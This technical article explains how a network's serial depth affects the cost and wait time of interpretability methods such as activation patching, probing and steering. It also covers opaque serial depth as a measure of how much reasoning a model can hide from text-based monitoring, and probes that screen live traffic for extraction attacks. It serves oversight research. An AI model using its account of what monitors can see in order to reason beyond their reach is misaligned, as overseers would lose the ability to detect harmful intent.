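# Serial depth as a bottleneck for alignment methods that intervene inside neural networks

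## Layers, activations and the ways to intervene on them

The serial depth of a neural network is the number of computations it must carry out one after another to get from input to output. In a large language model, most of that depth comes from the layers, which run in a fixed order, each using the results of the layers before it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use to test many of their methods, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Depth matters to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because many of its methods read or alter a network at particular layers, and a change at one layer affects what every later layer computes.

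Alignment researchers work inside networks to find what causes a behaviour, to detect it and to change it. Testing a model from the outside, by prompting it and grading its answers, is faster and cheaper but limited. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. They point out that outside tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and that a deceptive aim may not show in the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of "cognition related to dangerous behavior" among the field's goals. The results so far are mixed. According to Barez and colleagues, a plain written instruction often controls a model better than an intervention on its internals, and locating a mechanism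 does not guarantee control over it.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through its layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

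Between the layers runs a sum. Each layer takes the current sum as its input and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream: at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. If h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and f_l is the function that layer l computes, then

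h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)).

A layer usually has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position on its own. The MLP receives a stream to which the attention part has already added its output, so even a single layer contains two steps in sequence. The attention part itself consists of several heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which run side by side and whose outputs simply add up. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

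Applied from the first layer to the last, the update gives

h(L) = h(0) + f_0(h(0)) + f_1(h(1)) + … + f_{L−1}(h(L−1)).

For one fixed run, the terms can fairly be treated as independent contributions. But changing one term can change the later ones, because h(1) contains the output of f_0, h(2) contains the outputs of f_0 and f_1, and so on.

A two-layer network whose stream is a single number is enough to show the effect. The stream starts at h(0) = 1. The first layer outputs twice its input, so f_0(h) = 2h. The second outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 2, or 0 if it doesn't, so f_1(h) = max(0, h − 2).

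| Run | First layer's output | Second layer's input | Second layer's output | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| First layer's output set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second layer's output set to 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both outputs set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting the first layer's output to 0 lowers the final value by 3, although that layer had added only 2. The remaining 1 is lost because the second layer, which was not itself changed, now receives an input of 1 instead of 3. This is below its threshold, so it outputs 0. The same thing happens in real transformers, with vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers and dozens of layers.

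A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Each part of the network produces a vector of numbers, called its activation for that input. A backward pass starts from the output and computes gradients, the rates at which the output would change if each activation changed slightly. Like the forward pass, it goes layer by layer, but in reverse, because the gradient at one layer depends on the gradient at the layer after it.

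### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

Much of the literature uses one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how GPT-2 small finds the answer. They measured its success by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this form. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, call the task one of the most studied in the field.

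Many interventions need a pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt differs only in the detail that matters. For example, a clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so any difference between the two runs must come from who gives the drink.

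The choice of corruption determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe several corruptions of this sentence. Putting new names in the same grammatical places helps locate where the model represents the names themselves. Replacing the second "John" with a third name removes the repetition, which helps locate the parts that respond to a repeated name. Some researchers corrupt a prompt with random noise instead. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped names and found that the two methods identified different attention heads in GPT-2 small. They recommend swapping because they suspect that noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces.

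Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. For the Mary and John prompt, Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on receiving a typical output. They instead averaged the output over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps information about the grammar but removes information about which name occurs twice.

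Activation patching is more selective. It transfers one activation between the two runs, in three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of a single head in layer 9, with the stored clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

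The usual score is the share of the behaviour that the patch restores:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after the patch. The score is then 3/6, or one half. To map a whole model, a researcher repeats the patch at every place of interest. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters in words, does this for every layer and token position. Attribution patching avoids the repeated runs by estimating the effects from gradients.

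Every layer after the patch recomputes, so a component's score mixes its direct effect on the output with its effects through later components. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these, by letting the change reach only chosen later components. The score also reflects earlier layers, because the network computed the stored activation in layer 9 using clean versions of everything in layers 0 to 8. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, such a patch can restore the right answer by itself while an essential earlier component, patched alone, restores nothing.

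Patching can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run. This is called "noising", and it tests whether the behaviour depends on the original activation. Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run, or "denoising", tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, components A and B both feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring A or B alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either is enough, restoring one restores the behaviour, but corrupting one does no damage because the other still works. A score near zero for a single component can therefore mean either that the component is irrelevant or that its effect depends on another component.

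### Circuits, probes, steering vectors and dictionaries

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John prompt contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. On its main path, heads in early layers, including one in layer 0, respond to the second "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 use that signal to lower the attention that later heads give to "John". Three heads in layers 9 and 10 then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

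Faithfulness is the amount of the behaviour that remains when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. In this case the logit difference fell by 0.46 from its original 3.56, which left 87%. That figure flatters the 26 heads a little, since Wang and colleagues ablated only other attention heads and left all the MLPs running. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and they settle on a ratio:

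f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1. Even with a fixed formula, the score depends on the type of ablation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the type can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, so faithfulness figures from different papers are hard to compare.

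A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations of one layer. For instance, one could train a probe on the residual stream at layer 5 to predict which of the two names occurs twice. High accuracy would show that the information is present at that layer but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that later layers use it.

A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to an activation to shift the model's behaviour in a chosen way. Researchers commonly compute it by averaging the activations at some layer over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of the unwanted behaviour. Adding the steering vector v with strength α changes the activation from h to h + αv. In the running example, v could be the average over prompts that call for "Mary" minus the average over prompts that call for "John". If the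 later layers depend on that direction, adding v should raise the logit of "Mary".

A dictionary is a large set of directions, called features, trained so that a few of them at a time describe any activation at a given place in the network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the activation h itself as Dz, where the columns of D are the features and nearly all entries of z are zero. A transcoder instead reproduces an MLP's output from its input. Ideally, a feature has a meaning people can recognise, such as "this name has occurred before". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong on the Mary and John task, about one in five in the paper's run.

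*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Training a probe or a dictionary is observation, while ablation, patching and steering are interventions. The distinction matters for depth because a steering vector at layer 5 changes the input to layer 6, while a probe at layer 5 does not. Using a dictionary becomes an intervention when a researcher replaces the original activation with the dictionary's approximation and runs the rest of the network on it.

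### Cost, waiting and combination

Three questions about depth apply to all of these methods. The first is how much more computation a method needs as the number of layers grows. A method may need one run for the whole network or a separate run for every layer, and each run takes longer in a deeper network.

Researchers can often work on different layers at the same time by batching, which runs many inputs or variants side by side in one pass. For example, they can apply a patch at layer 3 and a patch at layer 9 to separate copies of the same prompt, so that neither affects the other. A serial step cannot begin until another computation has finished. If a steering vector for layer 9 has to suit a model that already has one at layer 3, work on layer 9 must wait until the layer 3 vector is ready. The number of serial steps is separate from the total amount of computation. More hardware can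 shorten a large job made of independent pieces, but it does little for a small job whose pieces must run in order.

The effects of separate interventions may not add up when the interventions are combined. In the two-layer network above, removing the first layer's output lowers the final value by 3, and removing the second's lowers it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 3, rather than the sum of 4, because removing the first layer's output already eliminates the second layer's contribution.

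Anyone who makes changes at several layers faces the same problem, and can fit the changes in three ways. Independent fitting computes each change on the unmodified model. All the changes can be computed at once, but the one at the second layer suits an input of 3, which may no longer occur once the first change is in place. Ordered fitting computes each change with the earlier ones already in place, so each layer gets the right input, but every change adds a serial step. Joint fitting adjusts all the changes together against one objective. It can account for their interactions, but each round of adjustment needs a pass through the layers in order.

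## What counting the operations shows

An experiment's total computation and waiting time have standard names in the analysis of parallel programs. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, define work as the total number of operations and depth as the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence. With P processors, a job cannot finish faster than its depth allows, or faster than its work divided by P. In practice, limited memory bandwidth and communication between chips add to the wait, as *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) points out for recurrent networks.

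For an ordinary forward pass, doubling the number of layers doubles both work and depth. In the formulas of Besta and colleagues, one layer's weights require about 4d² + 2·d·m multiplications per token, where d is the length of the activation vectors and m is the width of the MLP's middle stage. Doubling both d and m therefore roughly quadruples the work. Depth per layer grows only with the logarithm of d, because processors can add a long list of numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

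Measured times are consistent with this. *Shallow-π* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that removing layers shortened response time much more than removing image tokens did. On an H100, a fast data-centre GPU, removing tokens barely helped because the GPU was already processing them in parallel.

The table gives both costs for some generic procedures on a 32-layer model, in units of one forward pass.

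| Procedure | Total computation | Shortest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Read the activations at every layer | 1 | 1 |
| Compute gradients at every layer | about 3 | about 2 |
| Patch one site per layer, rerunning the whole network each time | 32 | 1 |
| Patch one site per layer, reusing the earlier layers | 16.5 | 1 |
| Make one choice per layer, each depending on the last, reusing the earlier layers | 16.5 | 16.5 |
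| Fit one change per layer, in layer order | about 1, plus the fitting | 1, plus 32 fits in a row |

### Reading and patching

Reading the activations at every layer takes one forward pass because the network computes them all anyway. The only other requirement is storage, which matters most for probes. Computing gradients at every layer also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass and a similar number of sequential steps.

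Patching costs more, since a changed activation makes everything after it out of date. Number the layers from 0 to L − 1. A patch inside layer l leaves the stream entering that layer as it was, so a researcher can take it from the unpatched run and compute only the L − l layers that remain. One patch at each layer then requires

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

layer computations, which is (L + 1)/2 passes. For L = 32 that is 528 layer computations, or 16.5 passes instead of 32. The clean and corrupted runs that supply the stored values add two more passes.

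This count is for a single site per layer. Patching each of the 12 heads in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers takes the equivalent of 12 × 6.5 = 78 full passes instead of 144, and patching every token position separately multiplies that by the length of the prompt. A deeper network has more layers to patch and each pass is longer, so the number of layer computations grows roughly with the square of L. With one site per layer, a 64-layer model needs 2,080 layer computations, almost four times as many as a 32-layer model.

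The wait grows only in proportion to L. None of the 32 variants depends on another's result, so they can run as separate rows of one batch. The row with the patch in layer 0 starts first, the row with the patch in layer 1 joins one layer later, and by the last layer the batch contains all 32 rows. If the hardware processes 32 rows as quickly as one, they all finish in the time of a single pass. A simpler program that starts all 32 rows at layer 0 takes just as long but does 32 passes' worth of computation.

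To measure the separate effects of two patches at different layers, a researcher needs to put them in separate rows. Attention mixes information between positions within a row but never between rows, so patches in different rows cannot affect each other. When patches share a row, they can interact, and the researcher can then measure only their combined effect, as when both layers of the two-layer network were set to 0. The later patch can even remove the effect of the earlier one. For example, overwriting the entire residual stream at layer 9 removes all effects of a patch at layer 3.

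### Choices and fits that have to wait

Experiments can't be batched when each one depends on the result of the last. Suppose a researcher goes through the layers in order, ablates one component in each, and keeps the ablation if the output barely changes. The test at layer 1 runs on a network that may or may not have lost a component at layer 0, so it cannot start until the layer 0 test finishes. Reusing the earlier layers still reduces the total to 16.5 passes, as it does for patching. But these passes must now run in sequence, which makes a chain of 528 layers instead of 32. Methods that find a circuit by greedily removing one connection at a time have the same sequential dependence.

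If each round compares several candidates, those candidates can share a batch. With m candidates per round and k rounds, the computation is up to mk passes, but the researcher waits for only k batches run one after another. The only way to avoid the wait between rounds is to run every possible branch in advance. Ten yes-or-no decisions can lead to 1,023 different tests (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), of which the researcher will use ten. Thirty-two decisions can lead to about 4.3 billion.

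Waiting for each result before choosing the next run can also save computation. Suppose a patch has no effect before a certain layer and its full effect from that layer on, and a researcher wants to find that layer. Binary search finds it among 32 layers in five consecutive runs. Patching every layer in parallel takes 16.5 passes of computation but gives the answer in the time of one pass. A laboratory with idle GPUs would prefer to patch every layer, but a student with one GPU might prefer binary search.

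The order of the layers also limits what a single pass can do. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library, NNsight, that represents an experiment as a graph of operations attached to the model's own. The graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment can read an activation at layer 3 and use it to change layer 9 in the same pass, but using layer 9 to change layer 3 takes a second pass.

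Fitting changes in layer order combines little computation with a long wait. Assume that each change depends only on the activations at its own layer. For example, it might remove the direction along which two groups of prompts differ most. The procedure is then:

1. Run layer 0 on the whole dataset and store its outputs.
2. Fit the change for layer 0 to those outputs and apply it to them.
3. Feed the changed states into layer 1 and repeat.

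Fitting the layers in order takes about one pass over the data in total, plus the fitting itself, because each layer processes the data once. If the fit changes the layer's own weights, the total is about two passes, because the layer has to run again with the new weights. However, no prompt can enter layer 1 until every prompt has gone through layer 0 and the fit there is complete. A 32-layer model has 32 such stops. Independent fitting avoids them because a single pass collects the activations for all 32 fits.

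Each fit requires keeping one layer's hidden states in storage, which takes 8.2 gigabytes for a million tokens at a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number. Each layer's states can overwrite the previous layer's, so the storage needed does not grow with depth. A researcher without the space can recompute the states from the first layer for every fit, but that brings the total back to 16.5 passes.

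The low count also depends on each fit being local. If the change at layer 3 has to improve the model's final output, every step of the fit needs a forward pass through the remaining layers and a backward pass to layer 3.

### Memory, devices and generated text

Batching shortens the wait but uses more memory. A forward pass that only produces an output can reuse the same working memory at every layer. Besta and colleagues estimate that this memory grows with d for each token, while the activations needed for a backward pass grow with L × d. For a 1,000-token prompt in a model with L = 32 layers and width d = 4,096, one vector per token takes 8.2 megabytes at a single layer and 262 megabytes across all layers. A real backward pass stores several such vectors per layer. If only eight patched rows fit in memory, 32 variants need four batches, so the wait is four passes instead of one.

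A GPU can also reach the limit of its arithmetic before it runs out of memory, and a larger batch then takes longer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts of the Mary and John type, using a machine with four H100s. With the NNsight library, it took 0.073 seconds on GPT-2 XL and 0.335 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model has fewer layers than GPT-2 XL (32 compared with 48) but about five times as many parameters, so total work probably mattered more than depth. The choice of software also affected the time, since another library, TransformerLens, took 0.205 seconds on GPT-2 XL.

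The largest models do not fit on one GPU. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. Engineers can split each layer across several devices, which is called tensor parallelism. The devices work on the same layer together and exchange partial results, so the chain of layers stays as long as before. Engineers can also give each device its own layers and send small batches through in a stream, which is called pipeline parallelism. Jiang, Cyr and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* that this method loses time to periods when devices sit idle, known as bubbles.

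When a model is split across four devices with eight layers each, a single batch keeps only one device busy at a time. Eight batches sent in a stream finish in 11 steps instead of 32, because the second device works on one batch while the first starts the next. Ordered fitting prevents this overlap. The device that holds layers 8 to 15 cannot begin on any batch until the changes at layers 0 to 7 are final, so three of the four devices are idle at any moment.

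Moving activations between machines can take longer than computing them. In Petals, different people's computers host different layers of a model. To patch an activation, a user has to download the hidden states, change them and send them back. NDIF, the shared service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, runs the experiment on the machines that host the model. Over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second, the two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching. The 8.2 megabytes in the example above would take 0.14 seconds to cross that connection in each direction.

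Text generation adds a second source of serial depth. A model can process existing text at all positions at once, but when it writes, each new token depends on the one before. Generating T tokens therefore takes about T times the depth of a single pass. Caching attention results for earlier tokens reduces the work but does not shorten the sequence. A 200-token answer from a 32-layer model requires running 6,400 layers in sequence, whereas computing a logit difference at the next token requires 32.

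Patched variants can still generate their answers in parallel, but each needs its own cache. With standard attention, the cache holds two vectors per token at each layer. For 1,000 tokens in the same 32-layer model, it takes up about half a gigabyte, or 17 gigabytes for 32 variants. An experiment that scores written answers can therefore run out of memory with far fewer variants than one that scores a single token.

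### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is only a rough measure of a network's longest chain of sequential steps, since a layer contains many steps and architectures divide their computation differently. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest computation between two readable points, and so measures how much step-by-step computation a model can do without leaving a readable trace. In a standard transformer, information from a late layer can return to an early layer only through a token that the model has written, so long reasoning must pass through text, where people can monitor it.

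To calculate serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent the network as a circuit, which is a diagram of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Adding up n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The network's serial depth is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. A limit on the circuit's size excludes giant lookup tables, which would make any network look shallow.

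Their worked example is an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a threshold function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies (1 step), adds up four numbers (2 steps) and applies the threshold (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies and adds up four numbers, which makes 3.

The total is 9, where a count of layers would give 2 or 3.

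Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the published figures for serial depth are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,662 at the maximum text length, and only 340 of that comes from text length.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports an upper bound on serial depth of 21,235 for the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B with a context of 256,000 tokens. The same software gives only 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, a larger model. The difference comes mostly from counting the steps of a sort. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, and its code sorts the tokens so that each expert can process its share in bulk. According to the paper, the model later reverses the sort, which exists only for efficiency and adds no real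 serial depth. The 21,235 is therefore a valid upper bound but a poor basis for comparing the two models.

What counts as readable can matter far more. DiffusionGemma, a related model, revises a whole block of text over up to 48 rounds and passes vectors from each round to the next. Its bound is 23,571 if those vectors are readable and 608,016 if they aren't. Engels and colleagues replaced most of the information in the vectors with a few likely tokens and saw no loss on benchmarks, which favours the lower figure, though they concede that the argument "is not airtight".

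A variant from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes the relation to layers easy to see. For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where S is the length of the text and the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 1,024 tokens, this comes to 32 × 75 = 2,400. Doubling the layers gives 4,800, while doubling the width gives only 2,528. Among ordinary transformers, then, the layer count does most of the work, and Sheffield and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two across open-weight models. One exception is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose high score comes from calculations with many steps but very little arithmetic. They treat this as a flaw in their definition.

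They also found that depth has grown slowly in recent open models, and they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If this continues, the waits described above will grow slowly too, but a change of architecture could make them grow faster. Some experimental models reason by feeding their final activations back in as input, without turning them into tokens. Ten such rounds through 32 layers form a chain of 320 layers, and patching one site per layer in every round would take 51,360 layer computations, compared with 528 for a single round.

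### Computing layers out of order

Several groups have tried to shorten the chain itself. They treat the activations at all layers as unknowns in a system of equations, where each layer's activations must equal what that layer computes from the previous layer's activations. A computer can then guess all the activations, correct all the guesses at once, and repeat until the equations hold.

*Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (Song, Meng and colleagues, 2020) uses Jacobi iteration, which recomputes every layer at the same time from the current guess for the layer before it. In the two-layer network, the correct values of the stream are h(1) = 3 and h(2) = 4. Suppose both guesses start at 1. The first round corrects h(1) to 3 but leaves h(2) at 1, because h(2) is computed from the old guess for h(1). The second round corrects h(2) to 4. The two rounds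 take as long as computing the two layers in order and do twice the work.

The method reaches the exact answer in at most L rounds. It saves time only when the guesses stop changing before then, which happens if layers depend weakly on the layers just before them. Using a simulation, Song and colleagues estimated a speedup of 2.1 times for DenseNets, image networks in which layers also receive the outputs of much earlier layers. The method did worse on ResNets, which pass a running sum from layer to layer as transformers do.

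Jacobi iteration has a similar problem with generated text. It guesses a block of tokens, revises them all in parallel, and ends with exactly the text the model would produce by choosing the most probable token at each step. But according to *XPress* (2026), an ordinary language model rarely settles more than one token per pass this way.

Newton's method makes better corrections by also using each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. *DeepPCR* (Danieli, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) replaces every layer with a linear approximation. Two consecutive linear steps can be merged into one, so 32 layers need only five rounds of merging. The method then makes new approximations around the improved values and repeats, which took at most six iterations in the paper's experiments. On small MLPs, it sped up the forward pass by up to 30 times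 and the backward pass by up to 200 times. But the forward pass only matched the speed of ordinary layer-by-layer computation at about 128 layers, which is more than GPT-3 has. The backward pass is already linear, so it needs no repetition, and it matched the ordinary speed at about 32 layers.

The gains also shrank as layers got wider, and language models have very wide layers. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains that the memory for the Jacobians grows with the square of the state's size. At a width of 4,096, one layer's Jacobian has 16.8 million entries for a single token. Because attention connects positions, the full Jacobian for 1,000 tokens would have about 17 trillion entries.

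Approximate versions of the method need far less memory. Gonzalez's *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) develops some and proves that they reach the answer in at most as many iterations as the chain has steps. If small differences shrink along the chain, the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of its length, but convergence is too slow to be useful if those differences grow.

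Jiang and colleagues accept some error in return for speed. Their method uses a coarse version of the network, with fewer steps, to carry information from one end to the other while groups of layers correct the details in parallel. This made training faster for deep transformers on several GPUs but introduced a systematic error into the gradients. A 128-layer model trained this way matched ordinary training at first, then diverged and stagnated. Switching back to exact computation, which their error check indicated was needed at about the 70,000th batch, fixed the problem. Patching experiments can tolerate less error because they measure the difference between two runs, which can be smaller than the error in either run. Another option is to alter the model. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports up to 1.29 times faster generation from Llama 2 7B after rearranging pairs of layers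 to run in parallel.

Attribution patching is the first iteration of Newton's method, with the unpatched activations as the initial guess. In the two-layer network, setting the first layer's output to 0 lowers h(1) from 3 to 1. Around h(1) = 3, the final value changes by 2 for every unit of h(1), so the first iteration predicts a final value of 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. The second iteration, which attribution patching omits, uses the slope at the new value of h(1) and corrects the prediction to 1.

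## Probes and searches run at every layer

Probing changes nothing inside the network, so a researcher can test every layer without one test disturbing another. A layerwise probing experiment looks for the same property at every depth:

1. Collect prompts with labels. For the Mary and John sentences, the label could be the name that occurs twice.
2. Run the model once on each prompt and save the residual stream after every layer, often at a single token.
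3. Train one classifier per layer on that layer's saved vectors. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
4. Test each probe on new prompts and compare accuracy across layers.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) applies this procedure to arithmetic, using a separate linear probe at each layer for details such as carries and the digits of the result. The paper treats accuracy close to 100% as a sign that the model has formed a stable representation by that layer.

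All the probes can train at the same time. At a width of 4,096, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property has 4,097 parameters, so training 32 of them takes little compute compared with the forward pass that supplies their data. If the right token is also unknown, *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) notes that a full sweep needs a probe for every combination of layer and position. With 32 layers and 512 positions, that is 16,384 probes.

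Storage is the larger burden. Ten thousand sequences of 512 tokens contain 5.12 million tokens, and each token's vector at a given layer, with 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, takes 8,192 bytes. One layer therefore takes 42 gigabytes, and 32 layers take about 1.3 terabytes. Keeping only the last token of each sequence reduces the total to 2.6 gigabytes. Whether all tokens or only the last are kept, a model with twice as many layers of the same width needs twice the space.

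Real projects reach these sizes. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), which tracks hidden states while models write out their reasoning, reports about 3 terabytes of stored files, most of them activations. Saving the activations slowed generation substantially, and the local runs took weeks to months. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training dictionaries, makes stored activations up to 3.6 times smaller by lowering their precision. At that ratio, the 1.3 terabytes above would shrink to about 370 gigabytes.

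Researchers can also recompute activations whenever training needs them, which saves disk space but repeats the forward passes. Two teams that built probes for commercial models disagree on which to do. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, recommend saving activations to disk, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, prefer to recompute them for probes that read many layers. Kramár's team attributes the difference to the number of layers read. Their own probes read one layer, whereas multi-layer probes multiply storage and loading time by the number of layers.

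### Capturing activations while a model writes

During text generation, some tools rerun the model for each layer they inspect. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, April 2026) describes a system that avoids these reruns, even for models spread over several GPUs.

Their system applies the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and converts an intermediate activation directly into token scores using the model's own final step. While the model writes, the system saves the newest token's vectors at each chosen layer. Once the text is complete, it converts all the vectors for a layer in one batch and keeps only the top few tokens. Waiting saves memory because a vector in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers, while a full set of token scores has about 128,000. For 1,500 tokens and 80 layers, the saved vectors take 1.97 gigabytes, or 5.9 gigabytes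 if the system also records the attention and MLP outputs separately.

On four RTX A6000 GPUs, Llama 3.1 8B produced 20 to 25 tokens per second with every layer captured. An older tool that reran the model layer by layer produced 0.6 on the same hardware, so 100 tokens took 166 seconds instead of 4. Llama 3.1 70B ran at about 20 tokens per second for outputs of up to 2,500 tokens. Desai and colleagues advertise 20 to 100 tokens per second, but none of the speeds they list for five models reaches 30. They compare their system with the older tool and not with ordinary generation, so it's unclear how much the capture slows a model.

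Commercial servers also complicate probing because they process tokens from many users' requests in one batch and rearrange the batch at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that matches each row to its request and can stop a request when a probe flags it. The delay depends on how many layers and tokens the probes read and how much computation each probe needs. On a laptop processor, eight small MLP probes on GPT-2 small added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time the model takes without them. Khatri has no GPU measurements yet, but expects the percentage to be larger there because the model runs faster and the activations have to leave the GPU.

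Activation capture can also go wrong without raising an error. In one popular serving engine, Llama-type layers return the MLP's output and the rest of the residual stream as two vectors. Software that saves only the first gives the probe a different quantity from the one it was trained on.

### Neighbouring layers and the choice among them

Suppose a probe scores the stream entering layer l as w·h(l), where w is its vector of weights. One layer later, the same weights would give

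w·h(l+1) = w·h(l) + w·f_l(h(l)).

If layer l writes little along the direction w, the two scores are nearly equal. High accuracy at ten neighbouring layers can then be a single finding measured ten times.

Probe accuracy often varies little from layer to layer. Dimofte and colleagues trained probes to predict the next move of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it navigated small mazes. Accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20. The best linear probe reached 81.8% at layer 17, compared with 80.0% at layer 15 and 25% for guessing. Khatri's toxicity probes on GPT-2 did about equally well at every layer tested from 3 to 11, with differences smaller than the sampling error.

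When probes perform equally well at several layers, the choice of layer can distort later experiments. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models to track how deeply brackets are nested and found perfect probe accuracy at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture. The layer that counted as best varied with the random seed. In a four-layer model of the Mamba type, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention, it was either layer 2 or layer 3. Removing the probe's direction at layer 2 reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 12 to 14%, but removing it at layer 3 caused no reduction. Jiang now selects the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

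The layers are not fully redundant, though. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic join the activations of all layers into one long vector and train a single linear probe on it. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information from a model. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) offers a compromise that picks layers one at a time. Before each new pick, it removes what the chosen layers already explain and then scores the rest. The selection is sequential, but each round needs only a quick regression on saved vectors.

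Reading extra layers adds little computation once a probe is in use. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on 46 layers of width 4,096 needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a larger classifier.

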